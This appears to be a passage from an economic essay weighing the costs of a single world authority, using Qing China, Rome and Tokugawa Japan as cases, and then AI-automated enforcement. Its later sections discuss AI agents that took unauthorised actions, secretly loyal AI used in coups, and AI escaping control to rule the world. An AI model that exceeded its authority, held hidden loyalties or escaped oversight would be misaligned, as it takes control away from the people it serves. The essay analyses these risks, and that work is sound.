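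The historian Peng Zeyi calculated that the Qing government spent about 420 million taels on the rebellions of the 1850s to 1870s, or about ten years of its silver revenue. Roughly 170 million of that went to fighting the Taiping. The deaths were a far greater loss than the money. Most historians estimate that 20 to 30 million people died in the Taiping war, while Cao estimates over 70 million.

These losses can be compared with what unity had saved. Suppose a divided China would have spent as much on armies as the average European country did under the assumption above. Each person would then have paid about 12 percent of a subsistence income more every year. If average income was twice subsistence, unity saved about 6 percent of output. Over the 170 years from 1680 to 1850, allowing for a smaller population in the early years, the savings add up to around six years of China's output in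 1850.

The cost of the war depends on how one values a life. The next table counts each death as either 25 years of lost production or 150 times average income, the rate Coe and Dalton used for modern wars. The results are in years of China's output, based on a population of about 430 million in 1850.

| Deaths | Lost production only | Full value of life |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 1.2 | 7 |
| 30 million | 1.7 | 10.5 |
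| 70 million | 4 | 24 |

If we count only lost production, the six-year saving exceeds the loss in every row. If we count the full value of the lives lost, the war cancels the saving even at the lowest death toll. Adding the other rebellions of the period would make the loss larger.

Europe also fought wars in those years, so some of the deaths would have happened in a divided China too. The wars of the French Revolution and Napoleon killed perhaps four million people, about 2 percent of Europeans. At the full value of life, those deaths equal three years of output. Including them raises the benefit of unity to about nine years of output, which is too close to the loss from a Taiping war of 20 to 30 million deaths to say which is larger.

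The end date also matters. If the comparison ran to 1945, Europe's side would include two world wars, which killed roughly 50 million people there, around a tenth of the population.

It is also unclear how much of the Taiping war was due to unity. Population growth, opium, a shortage of silver and defeat by Britain all contributed. But the government's limited presence in the countryside, which Sng attributes to the empire's size, made it easier for a sect to become an army.

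The Qing dynasty survived by giving power to provincial governors, who raised their own militias to defeat the rebels and kept much of the tax they collected, sending Beijing a fixed payment. Revenue grew greatly after 1850, as the model predicts when a smaller unit replaces a larger one. But when Japan attacked in 1894, only Manchuria and the province around the capital mobilised, and during the revolution of 1911 most provinces declared independence. A singleton that put down rebellions by giving power to its regions might soon have rivals again.

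### Rome

Scheidel (2007), in *From the ‘Great Convergence’ to the ‘First Great Divergence’*, estimates that two thousand years ago perhaps half of all people lived under either Rome or China's Han dynasty. Scheidel writes elsewhere that both empires moved from mass mobilisation for wars between states to professional armies.

When Rome's civil wars ended in 31 BC, the two sides had about 60 legions between them. The winner, Augustus, kept 28. With auxiliary troops, the army of the early empire had about 300,000 men for 60 to 70 million people, or roughly 5 soldiers per 1,000 people.

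The army took most of the imperial budget. The historian Richard Duncan-Jones put its share at over 70 percent in the middle of the second century, when it cost about 650 to 700 million sesterces a year, while other estimates are nearer half. Scheidel and Steven Friesen estimated the empire's yearly output at close to 20 billion sesterces, so the army cost between 2 and 3.5 percent of output. Today's divided world spends 2.5 percent of its output on its militaries. But Rome was much poorer, so its people had less to spare above subsistence. It also had to defend its borders against Germanic peoples and the Parthian empire.

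For more than two centuries the Roman empire had only two large wars over the succession, in AD 69 and after the murder of an emperor in 193. After that murder, the palace guard sold the throne to a senator who promised each man 25,000 sesterces, about 20 years of a legionary's pay. He ruled for nine weeks before a general marched in from the Danube and took power.

This was a simple form of the guardianship dilemma, and emperors paid more and more to manage it. They raised soldiers' wages and handed out bonuses when they took power. More than twenty emperors ruled between 235 and 284, and most died violently. Frontier troops left their posts to fight for rival candidates, and invaders took advantage. To pay the soldiers, emperors had cut the silver in the main coin to a few percent by about 270.

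No historian has a reliable total for what these wars destroyed, because the third-century economy is hard to reconstruct and plague did some of the damage. The empire recovered, but with a larger army and bureaucracy, so keeping the peace cost more than it had in the first two centuries.

### Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns

The warlords who unified Japan around 1600 left its regional armies in place. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, let some 260 lords run their own domains but controlled the lords themselves. A law of 1615 limited each lord to one castle, and he needed permission to repair it or to arrange a marriage. From 1635, lords generally had to spend every other year in the shogun's capital, Edo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages when they went home.

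Apart from a revolt in 1637 and 1638, Japan had more than two centuries without a serious war. Under the shogun's controls, the lords often spent half or more of their cash income on travel and their households in Edo. Some of that money bought things they would have wanted anyway, and much of it went to innkeepers and craftsmen, so only part of the spending was wasted. The system also let the shogun keep a small force of his own, because the lords themselves paid for the controls that kept them obedient.

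Japan did not save much on warriors, though. Samurai and their families made up around 6 percent of the population, and most lived on stipends from their lords. Many worked as officials, but the lords still supported far more samurai than a country at peace needed for defense. A world authority that bought off disbanded armies with pensions would have a similar expense for at least a generation.

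In 2014 Sng and Moriguchi compared Japan with Qing China and found that the Chinese state taxed less and provided fewer local public goods per person. Tokugawa revenue rose with the population, while Qing revenue shrank after 1750 even though the population grew. They attribute these differences to monitoring, which is easier in a smaller territory. They conjecture that this helped Japan respond better to Western power after 1850.

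The regime fell in 1868 to an alliance led by two western domains, Satsuma and Chōshū. The Tokugawa had defeated both in 1600 but let them survive with their own armies. The war that followed killed roughly 10,000 people.

### What the cases have in common

China and Rome both had smaller armies relative to their populations than nearby divided regions or the states they replaced, and both suffered heavy losses when order broke down. Japan's armed forces were not cheap during its long peace, but the shogunate's collapse did little damage. Its domains already had working governments, which took over after the shogun fell. In China and Rome, rivals fought to rule the whole empire. This suggests that a singleton with strong regional governments might lose less if it failed, although those governments would also make it easier to overthrow.

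Unity left China with weak state capacity, and some scholars think that rivalry strengthened European states. Kings who needed money for wars developed better ways to tax and borrow. The economic historians Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Bin Wong accept that European wars were very costly, but argue that the wars pushed manufacturing into walled cities, where producers used more machinery. They also think that peace made China the better place for trade. Ko and colleagues agree about trade but add that repeated collapses interrupted China's growth.

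They conjecture that the damage lasted because technical knowledge was held mostly in people's heads. When a third of the population died, much of that knowledge was lost, and later generations had to rediscover it. This would matter less to a modern authority, whose engineers could consult books and computers after a disaster. The loss of growth that Hanson fears from a world without competition would be harder to repair, and we cannot separate it from the effects of invasion in the history of these empires.

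## Would automated enforcement remove most of the overhead?

The Qing emperors and the Tokugawa shoguns ruled through people who could steal, desert or change sides. A future world authority might replace most of its soldiers, inspectors and reviewers with machines. The savings would depend on whether the machines obeyed and on how rival powers would use the same kind of machines if there were no world authority.

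### Copies with one aim

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the long-term effects of AI, made the economic case in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Dai started with why companies stop growing. A larger firm can spread its fixed costs over more sales, and monopolies that merge can supply each other at cost instead of adding a markup. But the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number, and at some size it outweighs these gains.

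Dai blamed most of that cost on people wanting different things. They hide information from each other and spend effort on looking good, and their employers pay auditors to check on them. If every worker were a copy of one AGI that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, these costs would almost vanish and the company could grow much bigger. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't run the whole economy. He thought some countries might put all their productive resources under an AGI that served one leader or a small group, and outcompete countries that refused.

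The same reasoning applies to a world police force. If its officers were copies that all shared the authority's goals, the authority would not have to keep a second force to watch them or pay them extra to refuse bribes.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah questioned how much of the overhead comes from conflicting aims. He told Dai that in the large companies where he had worked, the problem had been that the company's plan was too big and complicated for him to understand, not that his aims conflicted with the company's. Copies of one AGI would also have to explain their plans to each other, and that could take a lot of work.

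Dai answered with an arrangement Robin Hanson had described, in which each division of a giant firm runs like a separate company and the chief executive only looks for rare chances to gain by coordinating them, so nobody has to understand the whole plan. Shah objected that it is harder to tell which divisions are badly run when they no longer compete, though he guessed this effect was small. Dai replied that the firm could keep separate accounts and close any division that lost money. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims were the bigger problem. Dai still had some doubt, because Hanson had written that even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

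If Dai is mostly right, control loss would shrink a lot but not disappear. Suppose conflicting aims cause four-fifths of the loss at each layer of a hierarchy and misunderstanding causes the rest. Without the conflicting aims, a chain of ten layers that had delivered 60 percent of what the top intended would deliver 90 percent.

### Knowledge that can travel

Local officials also know things that the centre does not. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that this makes central planning unworkable, because nobody can collect everything that shopkeepers and foremen know in time to use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI weakens this objection because it can turn unwritten know-how into data that a headquarters can copy, and can process far more data than any human manager could.

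In their model, a headquarters deals with *N* local managers, each running an asset such as a shop. Coordinating a shop with others multiplies the return on extra effort by λ. A manager who owned the shop could get a fraction *α* of the uncoordinated return without any help from headquarters, which is a reason to work hard at it. Headquarters can keep track of only *K* shops. Central ownership is certain to be better if

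λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Suppose there are 100 managers and α is 0.2. If headquarters can keep track of only ten shops, coordination has to multiply returns by 12 before central ownership is sure to do better. If it can keep track of all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough.

Most of the evidence so far comes from ordinary computers. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest firms in American retailing had less than 15 percent of the market in the 1970s and have over 40 percent today. Better computers are only one possible reason for this growth, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

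They also note that AI that learns from past data does worse in rare situations, although they expect the human advantage there to shrink. A secret weapons programme is a rare situation, and the people with local knowledge of it want to hide it from the central authority, a motive Hayek's shopkeeper did not have. Sensors could collect some of the information a rebellious region would not volunteer, so an authority that relied on central knowledge would still need most of its monitoring.

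### Enforcers that stay the same

Human institutions drift as new people join them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that a regime could store a snapshot of a loyal AI system and keep replacing its workforce with fresh copies. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) concludes that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that competently pursue a fixed set of goals for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

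The case for automated enforcement rests partly on digital error correction. Suppose the authority's instructions take up a terabyte, about 8 trillion bits, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. The authority keeps several copies in different places, and once a year it resets every bit to the value found in most copies.

| Copies kept | How often a wrong bit gets through |
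|---|---|
| 3 | about 24 times a year |
| 5 | once in 12,500 years |
| 7 | once in 3.6 billion years |

The copies protect the system only if they fail independently, and they don't protect it against a person with the power to rewrite them all. The instructions would also leave some new questions unsettled, but the authority could restart an early copy and ask it.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a guide by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that AI could solve the problem of succession that Caplan stressed, because a machine that controls the army does not die and can keep pursuing a dictator's aims after his death. But the guide also says that new technology could help people share information and organise resistance. Its highly simplified calculation puts the chance of a totalitarian regime that lasts for millennia below 1 percent. Bostrom thought that widespread cryptography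 could make it harder to form singletons that depend on strong central control.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect better surveillance and lie detection to help authoritarian governments find dissenters, and to help catch bioterrorists and people planning a coup. A reliable lie detector would make inspections very cheap, because the authority could ask every factory manager about hidden weapons. A detector that was wrong once in 100 tests would be much less useful, because it would wrongly flag 10,000 out of a million honest managers.

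### What machines would save

Automation would cut the items that consist mainly of wages. The next table divides two of the singleton's costs from the example at the start into parts and shows guesses at the effect of automation. All the figures are invented percentages of annual world output.

| | Human enforcers | Machine enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Force to defeat a breakout | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Force to hold unwilling regions | 0.7 | 0.1 |
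| Monitoring | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Control of the enforcers | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Police, prisons and damage from rebellion | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Output lost to fear and bans | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | 3.4 | 1.4 |

Automation removes about three-fifths of the overhead here. The largest saving is on occupation troops and political police, because controlling a large population takes many of them. Most of the fall in monitoring costs comes from cheaper computing, since software already does most of the work in any system that watches everyone.

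Automation does not reduce the cost of the force needed to stop a region from breaking out. If drones halve the price of firepower, the region also gets twice as much for its money, so the authority still has to spend three times as much as the region to keep the margin in the earlier formula.

Automated enforcement would not reduce the output lost to fear, because people who think a machine is listening have as much reason to be careful as people who think a neighbour is. This loss would shrink if machines also did most of the world's productive work, since frightened people would then matter less to the economy, though they would be no better off. A ruler in such a world would need very few people's support, and the model by Alesina and his colleagues predicts that rulers like that prefer a single world state.

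### Whose orders the machines follow

These savings assume that the machines share the authority's aims, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that. In 2026, several developers reported that their AI agents had done things they were not authorised to do.

Identical enforcers would also fail together. Suppose an authority has 1,000 garrison commanders, each with a 1 percent chance of betraying it in a given year. If they act independently, about ten betray it each year, and the other 990 can deal with them. If all 1,000 are copies of one system with the same hidden flaw, each year there is a 99 percent chance that none betray it and a 1 percent chance that all do. The expected number of betrayals is the same, but the authority with identical commanders would fall after about a century on average.

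An authority that had dismissed its human soldiers would have nobody left to stop the machines that replaced them. A commenter on the version of *AI-enabled coups* posted to the forum LessWrong similarly argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and cannot easily use people to control it, which would make it much easier for the AI to take power for itself. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that AI far more intelligent than people might escape control and become the world's ruling power itself. Such an AI would also be a singleton, but people would have no say in what it spent on them.

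If the machines do obey, the danger moves to the people who give them orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse orders. Davidson and his colleagues think three things could remove that check: leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, somebody could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people could get exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. They consider the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials the most likely plotters, and think a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

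The guardianship dilemma would therefore remain, but a ruler would have to fear the engineers and board members who can alter the machines' instructions, and anyone who can break into their computers, instead of many ambitious officers. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that a cyberattack on an automated army is especially attractive because it can give the attacker control of the army instead of just disabling it.

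In the table, controlling automated enforcers costs only 0.1 percent of world output, but that figure excludes the risk that a faction captures the system. Suppose a faction has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of taking over for good, and its rule would then destroy a fifth of world output every year. If the interest rate is 3 percentage points above the growth rate, that loss has a present value of 6.7 years of output, so the expected cost is 0.67 percent of output a year, more than the 0.4 percent for controlling human enforcers.

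The authority could reduce the risk by using AI systems from several independent teams to check one another. At a generous guess of $50 billion a year, this would cost 0.04 percent of world output. It would help only if the systems had different flaws, and systems trained on the same data might well share the same flaws, even if different teams built them.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers how an AI project could become a world government without anyone planning it. The first project to build AGI would have to decide whose wishes the system follows, and the default would be those of its own governing board. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the project might soon be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army, and disarm every other power without bloodshed. The note calls this speculative and says nobody knows how fast or how concentrated such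 progress would be.

If it happened that way, the one-off cost of creating a singleton could be small. But other countries might see it coming and steal the software or attack the project, so the note recommends offering them large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. It also suggests that a coalition of democratic governments would be better than a company, because the other members could resist if one of them turned authoritarian. Each member would have a fixed share of the votes, since otherwise a country could gain power by rapidly multiplying its digital citizens. Fixed shares could become very unrepresentative, which would give people who had lost influence a reason to resist.

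The note proposes that the first arrangement expire after a set number of years, so that people can design a better one with the help of AI. This conflicts with locking in the machines' aims to save on supervision. Instructions that nobody can change would preserve every mistake in them. If the authority kept them open to correction, it would have to go on paying people to guard the correction procedure against plotters who might try to capture it.

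### Rivals can buy the same machines

Independent powers would also use AI to make weapons and defenses cheaper. Automation therefore helps the singleton only if it lowers the singleton's costs by more than theirs.

Cheaper arms may not save rival powers any money. Suppose two states compete for something worth *v* a year, and each gets a share of it equal to its share of their combined force. A state that buys *q* units of force at a price of *c* each, while its rival has *Q* units, gains

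v × q/(q + Q) − c × q

When each state does the best it can given what the other is doing, both spend

c × q = v/4

The price of force affects how much of it the two states buy, but not how much they spend. If v is 8 percent of each state's income, each spends 2 percent on arms. If drones halve the price of force, each still spends 2 percent but gets twice as many weapons.

Real military budgets vary more than this. They fell from 8 or 9 percent of world output in the early 1960s to 2.5 percent in 2025, although weapons had become far more powerful. The Cold War had ended, so states had less to compete for, which corresponds to a smaller v in the formula. But cheap destructive power has led to large stockpiles before. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s. They expect that a much bigger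 industrial economy could also build far more nuclear weapons, which would raise the expected damage from war even if military budgets did not grow.

AI could also raise the value of winning, and in the formula, doubling the prize doubles what both sides spend. Rendall and colleagues argue that the prospect of one country dominating the world by reaching superintelligence first could set off an intense arms race, because each side would fear being overtaken. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI.

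Nuclear deterrence might weaken too. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile shield. If so, the biggest powers would again have to fear elimination and need larger forces to prevent it. Fearon doubts that deterrence would weaken, because he thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's methods.

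Drones may favour attackers too. MacAskill and Moorhouse say it is currently much cheaper to build and operate a swarm than to defend against one. They calculate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit in a single large aircraft hangar. They count each drone as 16 cubic centimetres, but the dimensions they list (4 by 4 by 2 centimetres) make 32. At 32 cubic centimetres each, drones for today's 8.2 billion people would just about fill the hangar.

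A stock that small would also be a serious problem for a single world authority. A region that built it with automated factories would need few workers and no crews, so fewer people could tell an inspector about it. The authority would need either better monitoring than the 0.2 percent in the table would cover or a larger force.

Automation could also help rivals make agreements. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two nations that verifiably program their armies to obey a treaty, or a third-party "treaty bot" that enforces one. In Fearon's model, states have to stay armed in case a rival tries to eliminate them. If neither army could launch such an attack, both sides could disarm much further than they can now, even without a singleton. If treaty bots cut the cost of a divided world from 4.0 percent of output to 1.0 percent (another invented figure), it would cost less than the automated singleton,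 at 1.4 percent.

The obstacle is inspection. Rendall and colleagues expect AGI to help monitor arms control, but they point out that nobody can count AI the way inspectors count planes and missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often wrong. A state would have to be sure that its rival's drones could not receive new instructions on the day of an attack.

If treaty bots covered every power and nobody could defy them, they would arguably meet Bostrom's definition of a singleton. He imagined a machine that guaranteed only security and perhaps a few other minimal services, and that people would hardly notice in daily life. The cheapest divided world and the cheapest singleton might then be almost the same.

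### Orders that take years

Machine enforcers could also follow people into space, where distance would slow central control. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig put the round-trip signal time between Earth and Mars at about 4 to 21 minutes, but that range matches the one-way delay. A police drone on Mars would have to make its own decisions in a fight, but the authority could still change its orders the same day.

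Other stars are much further away. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that probes travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach the ten closest star systems in around a decade and most reachable galaxies in 30 billion years. If a settlement ten light-years away began to rearm, the news would take ten years to reach Earth, and a fleet would take another ten to arrive. In the breakout formula, a settlement that diverted 5 percent of its output for those 20 years would have weapons worth one year's output. To have three times as much, Earth would need to send a fleet worth three years of the settlement's output. If the settlement diverted 40 percent, the fleet would need to be worth 24 years of its output.

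The authority would therefore have to keep separate forces in each star system, which would be expensive because the systems could not share them. On Earth, one mobile force can cover ten regions as long as they do not all rebel at once. In the earlier example, such a force cost 0.15 percent of world output a year with a six-month delay. A star system that needed its own force to the same standard would spend 1.5 percent of its own output.

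These local enforcers could not wait for instructions, so the authority would have to settle their aims before they left. They would need fixed goals and error correction, but enforcers in neighbouring systems could compare their copies of the instructions only every decade or so. If one garrison changed sides, the others would learn of it years later and might not be able to do anything about it.

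MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that star systems are easier to defend than to attack, though they know of no standard analysis. Distance increases the resources an attack needs and reduces the gain from it, and a defender could surround the system with dust. A one-milligram grain would hit a spacecraft travelling at 99 percent of the speed of light with the energy of about 130 tonnes of TNT.

If they are right, a singleton could hardly ever recapture a lost system, so its control would depend almost entirely on the garrison already there. But independent systems would then have little to fear from each other and could protect themselves cheaply, so a singleton would not save them much on security. It might still prevent a wasteful race to settle the remaining stars.

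Bostrom's definition allows many singletons if they are too far apart to affect each other. The expansion of the universe will eventually separate distant galaxies this way, so an authority in one would no longer need to control or defend against the others. Independent settlements within a galaxy could still threaten each other, so a singleton would have to include them all. It might not need a central government if the enforcers in every star system had the same fixed aims, like the cultures with shared values in Bostrom's account. It would then have to fund a garrison in each system but would spend almost nothing on central administration.
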